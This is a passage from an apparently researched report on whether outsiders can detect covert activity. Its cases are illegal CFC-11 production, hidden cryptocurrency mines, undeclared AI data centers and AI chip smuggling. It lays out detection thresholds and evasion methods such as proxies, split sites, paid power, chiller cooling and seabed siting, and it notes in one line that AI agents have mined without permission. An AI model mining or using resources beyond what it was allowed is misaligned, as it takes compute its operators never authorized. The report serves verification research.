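Investigators had already linked CFC-11 to China by other means. After the 2018 paper, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a nongovernmental organization, contacted 25 Chinese foam and chemical companies through online trading sites. Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reports that 18 of the 21 that replied admitted using CFC-11. They said it was cheaper and worked better than the legal substitutes. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) describes using CFC-11 as common practice in the industry, and laboratory tests later found the gas in foam samples from companies that EIA had investigated. Reporters from The New York Times followed similar evidence to Xingfu, an industrial town in Shandong, for *In a High-Stakes Environmental Whodunit, Many Clues Point to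 China*. By late June 2018, EIA and the newspaper had pointed to eight factories, according to UN Environment (2018).

The illegal production was widely known within the trade. Some companies advertised the gas on the internet, and some boasted to EIA that local officials telephoned them before inspections. Workers at a factory in Hebei hid their materials when they received such a warning. Chinese authorities had also found some of the production themselves. In 2015, inspectors in Shandong discovered that one company had made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 between November 2011 and October 2012. By then, Montzka was trying to find the source of the extra gas.

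China's environment ministry disputed the scale. According to Caixin, one objection was that 7,000 tonnes of emissions implied about 70,000 tonnes of illegal use a year, more than the country's quota for the main legal substitute. This assumes that only a tenth of the gas escapes during use. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) cites industry estimates that 4 to 10 percent escapes during production and another 17 to 50 percent during foam blowing. At those rates, producing 13,000 to 34,000 tonnes a year would account for those emissions. Liu and colleagues cite a range of 100 to 2,000 tonnes a year for small illegal plants, so there could have been from seven to more than 300 such plants.

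Inspectors in China checked 1,172 companies in 2018 and detected CFC-11 at only ten. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reports that two raids yielded 30 tonnes. EIA's Clare Perry told Cooling Post, a trade news site, that China had located only three production sites, while the treaty's technical experts estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. A raid can seize only what is in stock that day, but the warnings to factories probably explain the gap better than an absence of factories does.

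### How quickly the emissions fell

| Period | Global emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

These figures come from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021). The global estimates include a correction for changing winds, but the correction barely changed the size of the original increase. By late 2019 the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 was falling by 1 percent a year, faster than at any time since regular measurements began in the 1970s. That autumn, CFC-11 at Mauna Loa no longer rose and fell with other pollutants from Asia.

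Montzka and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere. According to UNEP (2019), China gave its provinces portable detectors and built six testing laboratories. Emissions of two related chemicals indicate that production in eastern China began to decline during 2017 and 2018. Part of the decline may therefore have come before the May 2018 paper, which suggests that publicity was not the only cause.

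The earliest large batch of illegal gas with a known date is the one from Shandong, which makes November 2011 a reasonable starting point.

| Date | Event | Time since November 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Global emissions begin to rise | 1 to 2 years |
| 2014 | Montzka notices unusual samples | 2 to 3 years |
| 2015 | Shandong inspectors discover the company | 3 to 4 years |
| November 2017 | Montzka and colleagues submit their paper | 6 years |
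| May 2018 | The paper appears | 6½ years |
| June–July 2018 | Investigators identify factories | Just over 6½ years |
| May 2019 | Rigby and colleagues trace emissions to eastern China | 7½ years |
| 2019 | Emissions return to their earlier level | 7 to 8 years |

The detection lag was therefore about six years. It could have been up to two years longer, because some of the 14 cases of illegal production that the Chinese government counted between 2010 and mid-2018 may have started before the Shandong batch. After Montzka saw the anomaly, he and others spent about half of the lag ruling out errors and natural causes. Once they published, investigators found factories within weeks. Much of the damage was still to come, because the illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 held in foam, which will slowly leak out.

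### Physical traces and inside knowledge

The CFC-11 producers could hide their buildings and paperwork, but some of the gas escaped whenever they made or used it, and more escaped as production grew. Anyone with accurate instruments and a long enough record could measure total emissions without knowing where they came from. Biopreparat's operators had strong reasons to contain their product, and the Sverdlovsk accident shows how little might escape even in a disaster. They could expand the program without releasing more of the product or telling more people what it was for.

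Even if a covert project cannot avoid leaving a trace, the trace must be large enough to detect. Montzka and colleagues could estimate a year's global emissions only to within about 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes. The Shandong company's entire output was smaller than that, so global measurements would not have detected its production by itself. Air measurements revealed the industry's combined emissions, and people then had to identify the companies. Pasechnik, by contrast, could explain the purpose of particular institutes as soon as he arrived in Britain, but nobody could have predicted when someone like him would come forward.

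Without such people, a trace can remain unexplained for years. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common refrigerant. EFCTC's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), a summary by an industry association, puts the difference between reported emissions and those inferred from the atmosphere at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes in 2023. The difference was about as large in 2022.

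## Hidden cryptocurrency mining

A cryptocurrency mine is a room or warehouse full of specialized computers that use electricity to earn money. Thousands of secret mines have operated in countries that ban mining or where miners steal electricity. Governments have often known roughly how much mining was happening but have had far more trouble finding the machines. Scientists could similarly calculate total emissions of CFC-11.

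### What a mine does and what it gives off

Computers that mine bitcoin compete to add the next batch of transactions, called a block, to a shared public ledger. To win, a miner must find a number that gives a result starting with enough zeros when it is run through a fixed formula with the block's data. The only way to find one is to guess. Since April 2024 the winner has received 3.125 bitcoins per block, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). The network adjusts the difficulty so that somebody wins about every ten minutes.

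Anyone can therefore calculate how much mining is happening worldwide. The hashrate, or number of guesses per second, is approximately

H = D × 2³² / t,

where D is the published difficulty and t is the average number of seconds between blocks. With a difficulty of 131 trillion and a block every 600 seconds, this gives about 940 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 940 billion billion guesses. A miner who hides his location still adds to this total.

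Like a small AI data center, a mine runs day and night. A modern machine draws about 3.3 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. The machines are easy to move, and operators often stack them in containers for transport (Energy Information Administration, *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations*, 2024). Before the ban, Chinese miners moved with the seasons to follow cheap hydropower. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, reports that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 percent to 61 percent during the 2020 rainy season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55 percent to 10 percent.

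Mining is easier to spread across many sites than some AI work. Each machine guesses on its own and exchanges very little data, so a miner loses almost nothing by splitting 1,000 machines among 40 buildings. Training a large AI model usually requires fast links between chips, but running many separate copies of a finished model does not, so mining is a better guide to hidden computing that runs models than to hidden training. Some criminals mine on hijacked computers, and AI agents have mined without permission, but neither kind of mining needs its own premises.

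### China after the 2021 ban

China did more cryptocurrency mining than any other country until its government ordered miners to stop in June 2021. The best record of what followed comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge.

| Month | China's share of global hashrate | China's hashrate (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Not given |
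| April 2021 | 46% | Not given |
| May 2021 | 44% | 70.9 |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30.5 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 |

*The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) gives the May figures, and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) gives those from September 2021 onward. China's January hashrate is its share multiplied by the hashrate of the whole network. China's share fell slightly between September and January, but the amount of mining there grew by about 30 percent.

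The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where mining takes place from data supplied by mining pools, rather than by observing mines directly. Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and divides the winnings, and the pool's servers record the internet address of each miner who connects. The Centre's *Methodology* explains that a few pools convert these addresses into shares by country and send the Centre only the totals. The pools in the sample handle between 32 and 38 percent of global hashrate, and the Centre assumes that the rest of the network has the same geographic distribution.

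A miner can defeat this method with a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy service, which makes the connection appear to come from elsewhere. Even the data that showed China at zero contained signs of this. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany together had 9 percent of reported hashrate, or about 11 EH/s. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) attributes this to rerouted connections because there was little or no evidence of real mining growth in either country.

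The Centre thinks miners are unlikely to have found or built enough hidden sites in a single month to account for the jump in September. It thinks many had already been mining behind foreign proxies and then switched to local ones. They had a financial reason to switch, because a slow connection makes it more likely that another miner's block will reach the network first.

The Centre's totals give a rough estimate of how much mining was concealed. In August the network ran at about 121 EH/s, none of it attributed to China. In September it ran at about 137 EH/s, with 30 attributed to China and 106 to other countries. The capacity reported outside China fell by more than 14 EH/s, even though Kazakhstan's was growing. Miners are unlikely to have shipped that many machines back into a country that had just banned them. If the machines had been in China all along, they account for nearly half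 of the September "return" and about a fifth of China's mining before the ban. The estimate relies on a sample that covered a little over a third of the network.

Most Chinese miners must have switched off their machines at first after the ban. Global hashrate, which includes machines that use proxies to hide their location, fell by 38 percent in June, roughly China's whole share. It then recovered by 20 percent in July and August, and Rauchs took this as a sign that some Chinese machines had been set up abroad. Part of the recovery may instead have come from miners in China who switched their machines back on and used proxies to appear to be abroad.

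Outsiders took less than a year to establish that substantial mining continued in China. CNBC described underground miners there in December 2021, and the Centre published its figures in May 2022.

The Centre's published map stops in January 2022, so later estimates come from companies that serve the industry. Hashrate Index, which belongs to the mining company Luxor, combines pool data with information on machine sales and on the software that machines run (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Philpot (*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2026) puts China at 12.2 percent of world hashrate in the third quarter of 2026, or about 115 EH/s. Estimates from different firms do not agree closely. CryptoQuant estimated China's share at 15 to 20 percent in late 2025 (Channels TV, *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds*, 2025), while Hashrate Index put it at 14 percent around the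 same time (TheEnergyMag, *Miner Weekly*, 2025).

Even by the lowest of these estimates, Chinese miners make about 60 percent more guesses per second than they did just before the ban, though with better machines. If those machines use 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible range for a mixed fleet, they draw 2.3 to 3.5 gigawatts, enough to power 2.3 to 3.5 million H100 chips.

By contrast, China was not among the top five countries by power use in a survey of miners that covered about 48 percent of global hashrate in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The most likely reason is that illegal miners do not respond to surveys.

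### Stolen electricity in Malaysia

In Malaysia, miners break the law by stealing electricity, usually by bypassing the meter or tapping a power line. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found miners doing this at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025. It put its losses at 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion, according to Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025). That comes to roughly 330,000 ringgit, or $80,000, per site.

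*Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that police seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026. The average of 25 machines per raid, which would draw about 80 kilowatts, suggests that the sites are small. Together, though, they used a lot of power. At 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, close to what Malaysian businesses pay, the utility's losses correspond to about 200 megawatts running continuously for more than five and a half years. This would be enough for 200,000 H100s, and it includes only the sites that the utility found. The figure is roughly plausible, since Philpot's estimate of 6 EH/s for all Malaysian mining in 2026 implies 120 to 180 megawatts.

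The official counts are hard to compare. A deputy minister said in July 2025 that there were 2,399 cases in 2023 and 2024, according to The Vibes (2025). That is about 100 a month, half the average rate implied by the utility's count of premises. Either the utility found most of the premises in other years, or one case can cover several premises.

Malaysian investigators use drones to look for unusual heat and handheld sensors to detect abnormal power use (Ngo, *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity*, 2025). Some inquiries begin when neighbors complain about strange birdsong, which miners play from recordings to cover the noise of their machines. The utility also monitors consumption with smart meters (The Block, *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining*, 2025). It keeps a database of the owners and tenants of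 suspected premises so that investigators can link addresses (Free Malaysia Today, *TNB lost RM4.57bil to illegal bitcoin mining since 2020*, 2025). Police, energy regulators and anti-corruption officials conduct raids together (DW).

### How large a theft must be to stand out

A utility can detect theft without knowing who is responsible by comparing the electricity it sends into part of its network with what customers' meters record. Engineers call this an energy balance. Some of the difference is ordinary loss, mostly heat from wires and transformers. The unexplained part is

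U = E − M − λE,

where E is the energy sent in, M is the sum of the customers' readings and λ is the expected share of ordinary losses.

A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to a neighborhood. Suppose one supplies 3 megawatts on average and normally loses 5 percent, or 150 kilowatts. The measured loss varies from month to month because meters are slightly inaccurate, customer records contain mistakes and losses depend on demand. Suppose also that this variation has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, or 30 kilowatts, and that the utility investigates when the loss is at least two standard deviations above normal. A theft then has to reach about 60 kilowatts, the power used by 18 mining machines, to stand out.

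If the errors follow a normal distribution, the utility has an 18 percent chance of noticing a ten-machine mine in any given month. For 25 machines, the size of an average Malaysian raid, the chance is 77 percent, and for 50 it is more than 99.9 percent. But a utility with 10,000 such feeders would also get about 230 false alarms a month. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would cut that to 13 or 14, but would also reduce the monthly chance of noticing the 25-machine mine to 40 percent.

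The location of the meter matters more than the threshold. The table keeps the same 1-point variation and the two-standard-deviation rule.

| Where the utility measures supply | Average load | Theft that stands out | Mining machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main substation | 50 MW | 1,000 kW | About 300 |
| Feeder | 3 MW | 60 kW | About 18 |
| Neighborhood transformer | 300 kW | 6 kW | About 2 |

Hourly readings also help, because a mine keeps running at night, when other demand falls. If demand on the feeder halves, the heat lost in the wires falls to about a quarter, because it depends on the square of the current. Ordinary losses would then be around 40 kilowatts, while a 25-machine mine would still draw about 80.

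Splitting a mine into smaller sites does not always keep it hidden. Someone who puts 250 machines on one feeder is almost certain to trigger an alarm in the first month. Spreading them over 25 feeders lowers the chance to 18 percent for each site, but the chance that at least one site triggers an alarm is still 99 percent. The miner would then lose only ten machines per discovery instead of 250, unless investigators can trace the first site to the others, which records of owners and tenants can help them do.

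The calculation also depends on knowing what normal losses are. If miners were already stealing power when the utility set its baseline, their consumption looks like part of the ordinary loss. An energy balance also detects only theft. A miner who pays the bill looks like any other customer with steady demand, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a load of 100 kilowatts is unremarkable among the millions of mid-size commercial customers. A hidden AI operator that could afford its electricity could avoid detection by an energy balance by paying for it.

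### How long individual sites ran

For nearly all of the Malaysian sites, only totals exist. Neither the ministry nor the police has published a list of when each mine started and when it was found, so nobody can calculate the distribution of detection lags.

The losses allow an estimate of how long the average mine ran before it was found. At 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, a loss of 330,000 ringgit represents about 730,000 kilowatt-hours. A mine with 25 modern machines would use that much in about a year. With 50 such machines it would take six months, and with 25 older machines drawing half as much power it would take two years. The estimate also mixes the utility's count of premises with the police's count of raids, which cover different periods. An average of six months to two years seems reasonable for the mines that were found.

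Two raids in July 2026 suggest shorter detection times. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) describes "month-long" operations at four premises with 71 machines, which had reportedly earned between 25,200 and 31,500 Singapore dollars. That seems high for a month, since at mid-2026 mining revenues, 71 machines making 100 to 200 trillion guesses per second each would need about six weeks to three and a half months to earn that much. The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026) gives the value of the power stolen in the other case. If that figure covers the whole theft, the 62 machines had been running for about four weeks.

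Detection may have become faster since the utility adopted smart meters, but two cases are too few to show it. Police may also be more likely to announce a start date when the mine is recent and the suspects are still there.

### The American inventory

In most of the United States, mining is legal and miners have little reason to hide, but the government still had trouble locating them. By early 2024, the U.S. Energy Information Administration had compiled a list of 137 mining sites from trade publications, company accounts, news articles, internet searches and mining companies' written replies to questions from members of Congress.

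The agency found the maximum power demand of 101 sites, totaling 10,275 megawatts, or about 2.3 percent of average American demand. It had both the location and capacity of only 52 sites. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service was still warning that the map of these sites was incomplete.

Estimates of total electricity use were also imprecise. Using the Cambridge Centre's data, the agency calculated that Bitcoin mining in the United States used between 25 and 91 terawatt-hours in a year. From its own list of sites, it estimated about 70, assuming they ran at 80 percent of capacity. The second estimate falls within the first range, but that range is so wide that the agreement does little to confirm it.

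The agency attributed the difficulty to several causes. Mines range from a single workstation to a huge data center, they move in search of cheaper power, and their operators often do not publish how much they use. Truthout adds that small sites are often exempt from local permits, while private contracts with utilities conceal the consumption of many large ones. The agency got its best results from data that power plants already had to report. Plants must report how much electricity they generate and how much they use on site, and the agency saw both rise at five small plants after miners moved in.

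To fill gaps in its data, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) required miners to answer a survey from February 2024. The mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued, objecting to the emergency procedure. The government settled and withdrew the survey within weeks, according to Fortune (2024). It also agreed to destroy the answers it had already received, as Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle* reports.

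The largest mines are easy to see. Two in Rockdale, Texas, can each draw up to 500 megawatts, about 6,000 times as much as a typical Malaysian site. In January 2026 the satellite company SatVu published a thermal image of a mine in the town and said it showed which parts of the site were running (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). SatVu already knew where the mine was, so the image is better evidence that outsiders can monitor a known mine than that they can find an unknown one.

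### Why knowing about the mining did not stop it

Each source of information only partly narrows the search for hidden mines. The difficulty published with each Bitcoin block reveals the computing power of the whole network, and data from mining pools may show which country or province miners are in. A utility can trace stolen electricity to a feeder line, but someone still has to check the buildings on it. Outsiders looking for mines in China have the difficulty and pool data but cannot get the utility's data, which would not reveal miners who pay for their power anyway.

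Closing a site after the authorities find it may achieve little. Malaysian police made 629 arrests in those 3,049 raids, about one for every five raids. Whoever finances a mine can often buy more machines and rent another building. Police seized the 62 machines from two mines in the town of Seri Iskandar in July 2026, and they seized another 48 there in November, according to Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*. The second seizure may have involved different people, but the first evidently did not deter them.

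It is hard to tell how much enforcement has reduced mining in China. Philpot estimates that Chinese hashrate fell by 8 percent in the year to mid-2026 and attributes the fall to enforcement in Xinjiang. But bitcoin's price also fell by about half from its October 2025 peak, which led miners in many countries to switch off older machines.

Hashrate in a country that bans mining is an unreliable measure of how much mining its government has failed to find, because some governments tolerate mining or do it themselves. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet Philpot's estimate of the country's hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s that quarter. A Venezuela specialist told Philpot that the state runs the overwhelming majority of mining there.

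Iran licenses some miners and has tried to suppress the rest. In May 2021 President Hassan Rouhani said that about 85 percent of the country's mining was unlicensed, and he banned all mining for four months. Iran's share in the Cambridge Centre's data fell from 4.6 percent in April 2021 to 0.12 percent in January 2022, though proxies could explain part of the drop. Philpot estimates that Iranian miners were producing about 9 EH/s by early 2026, more than twice what the Centre had reported for August 2021. Then American and Israeli strikes in late February disrupted the power grid, and the figure dropped to about 2 EH/s. Most of the machines shut down because they lost reliable electricity, not because anyone found them.

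## Undeclared AI data centers and smuggled chips

Police and utilities have uncovered thousands of secret cryptocurrency mines, but few hidden AI data centers have been found. Most of the evidence on whether outsiders could find a hidden data center comes from tests on sites that nobody was hiding, which probably makes the task look easier than it is. Chip smuggling is a more realistic test, because smugglers try to avoid notice and investigators have caught some.

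### An inventory of AI chips

Epoch AI located only about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips and did not trace 4.5 million of the total to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten divide these 4.5 million into 1.12 million attributed to China and about 3.4 million belonging to smaller known companies or unknown owners.

The 15 percent figure understates what outsiders can find, because Epoch AI was looking only for large sites. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list of sites covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lay between 30 and 79 percent. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the first counts chips and the second computing capacity. The list held 96 sites, most of them in the United States, and Epoch AI estimated their computing equipment's power capacity at 15.1 gigawatts.

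Epoch's searches usually begin with a published clue. After The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts looked through satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings they found to a known Amazon site in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while searching an Ohio business park for a Meta data center. An operator hiding a data center would not announce it and might not apply for permits, so analysts would have much more land to search.

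Once they have a location, the analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate the power of the computers by multiplying the number of cooling units by the capacity of each, then dividing by a factor that accounts for heat from other equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The method fails if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

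Amazon's standard building is a more serious problem because it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. A large site can therefore lack the most useful signature even when no one is trying to hide it, though Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

### A classifier that missed four small sites

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a satellite-image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

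Four misses are weak evidence of how often the program would fail on small sites in general. If it could recognize half of such sites, it would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could become unreliable anywhere in that range.

Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. If a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand buildings, a search of a million buildings would leave analysts with 1,000 innocent sites to check. This may be why Epoch, which has to find its sites first, says it probably misses many data centers below 100 megawatts, ten times the size at which Clymer's program succeeded.

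### Why cooling stops giving a site away

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat in a building of 2,000 square meters, or 5,000 watts per square meter. That is about half the power density of a gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium and 30 times that of a centrifuge plant. A 12-meter container with 100 H100-equivalents produces around 3,400 watts per square meter. Small sites are harder to find because ordinary equipment can remove their heat.

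| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Typical cooling | If nobody hides the site | If the operator hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Detectable | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Mostly detectable | Outsiders could not rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | Harder still |
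| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive outside | Nothing distinctive outside |

The operator of a covert data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents has to hide its cooling and a power supply big enough for a small city. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that off-grid power may become less suspicious if governments encourage ordinary data centers to generate their own.

Cooling towers would make a 10,000-chip data center stand out because they usually serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Large towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. An operator who cared more about secrecy than cost could avoid towers by using many air-cooled chillers, which also cool OpenAI's huge site in Abilene, Texas. The rows of chillers would be visible,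 but they could belong to some other business.

The chillers used at 1,000 are long boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad. Buildings with central chillers make up 19 percent of American commercial floor space, while buildings with packaged air conditioners, the kind used at 100, make up 58 percent.

Other search methods become less useful at about the same sizes. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but only of the outside, and a government can close its airspace to them. Utilities can monitor electricity use, as they do to find cryptocurrency mines, but the number of possible sites grows quickly as the sites get smaller, from an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide to 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Network monitoring does little to detect training, because most of the traffic between chips never leaves the building. Seismic and acoustic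 sensors have to be close to a site, so they can be used to check a suspected site but not to search a region.

The 10-megawatt threshold rests on Clymer's analysis alone. A more determined search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Koopmanschap and Barten are even less certain about deliberate concealment. They say only that outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The facts about cooling equipment are more certain than the threshold because they come from building surveys and manufacturers' designs.

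### Watching known sites in Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images are better at checking claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests such images on two sites that their owners had announced.

Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, said in October 2024 that it had begun building a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. An image from the day before showed disturbed ground, which supported the claim. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later said the first phase would be finished in December 2026.

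An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows a few storage units and two fenced yards near a power station. Nobody could have recognized a data center from that image. Builders normally clear the land, lay foundations, put up the steel and enclose the building before they install the cooling and substations. These projects usually take 18 to 30 months, so an analyst without other information might recognize one only late in that period.

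In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines to power its Colossus site. Photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 turbines there by April 2025. Residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October 2025 showed 12. The photographers knew where to look and how many turbines to expect. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers without such information.

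The images also helped estimate power. The local utility had said that one substation at the site would supply 150 megawatts, so a new one of about the same size implied another 150, which matched the utility's later announcement. Epoch's cooling method gave a much wider range of 200 to 500 megawatts for the whole site.

### Data centers on the seabed

A state could put its computers underwater to hide them from satellites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether 100,000 H100-equivalents could run in sealed capsules on the seabed. The chips would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and fill 75 to 100 2-megawatt capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. No independently verified underwater capsule has yet reached 2 megawatts.

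Seawater would carry away the heat, and satellites would probably not notice. The rise in water temperature is roughly

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d),

where P is the heat released per second, v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster and d is the depth over which the warm water mixes. The constant c is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by one degree, about 4 million joules. With 200 megawatts, a width of 100 meters and a mixing depth of 10 meters, a current of only 0.17 meters per second keeps the rise to 0.3°C. Natural variation is at least as large. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts could warm the surface layer by about 2.4°C, so an operator would have to avoid sheltered water.

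Transformers in the capsules would hum at 100 or 120 hertz. A floating listening device might pick up the sound from 5 to 20 kilometers away, so it would usually have to be inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same tones, so investigators would need a closer look to identify the source.

Construction would be harder to hide. Building the capsules requires shipyards that can make large pressure vessels, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables such a site would need. Analysts can monitor both the shipyards and the ships by satellite.

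Maintenance is the greatest practical difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians could not open a capsule to replace a faulty cable. Running separate copies of a finished model should be less fragile, because one broken machine doesn't have to stop the others.

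Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data center in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract little attention.

### Who smuggled chips to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects smuggling allegations from indictments and press investigations. The table lists its larger entries and the smaller American prosecutions, with values at manufacturers' prices.

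| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees (US indictment) | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed (press reports) | 50,000 | About 111,000 | About $1.7 billion |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | $250 million |
| Li Ming | About 5,600 | About 5,600 | $140 million |
| Hao Global (US plea deal) | 1,776 | 1,776 | Not given |
| ALX Solutions (US prosecution) | About 1,600 | About 1,600 | Not given |
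| Janford Realtor (US prosecution) | 400 | 126 | Not given |

Most of these allegations remain unproven. The values for Aperia and Li Ming probably refer to a Singapore case in which the authorities arrested three people. The two values add up to $390 million, which is also the value of the AI servers in that case, as described by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank.

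In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia chips through a front company. According to the indictment, that company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying, and brokers sent most of them on to China. Servers worth $510 million allegedly reached China in April and May 2025. The indictment was public by April 2026, about a year later, but the scheme had allegedly grown over time, so the full delay was longer. Officials became suspicious sooner, since the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment.

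The allegation against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, comes from comparing two counts. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nuclear inspectors make the same kind of comparison when they audit plutonium, where a discrepancy of a few percent can fall within measurement error. In Megaspeed's case, more than a third of the chips were missing from the count. The discrepancy does not show where they went, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none reached China.

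A physical inspection did not necessarily stop a smuggler. Nvidia sent staff to check the installation of one broker's order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, because the order was so large. Epoch still includes it in its list of smuggling attempts, which excludes those known to have failed.

Other smugglers used simple methods. CNAS describes overseas shell companies and shipments relabeled as tea or toys. Court records from a prosecution reported by Fortune (2026) show one alleged smuggler telling another to delete every mention of China from a business message. The other replied that they had already shared those details with other people.

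C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used public Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes in China bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million and formed part of much larger contracts. The buyers may have seen little need for secrecy because selling such chips is legal within China.

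Restricted hardware also comes from sources other than smugglers. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon from which chips are made, before the US government found out. That is several times the number of finished chips in most estimates of smuggling.

### How much smuggling went unseen

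The known cases on Epoch's list total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that, and without those two discoveries the known total would be about 30,000. Another large operation could be missing from the list because nobody has exposed it yet.

Three estimates try to include the smuggling that nobody detected.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
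|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives CNAS's result more loosely, as between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, built its estimate on the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

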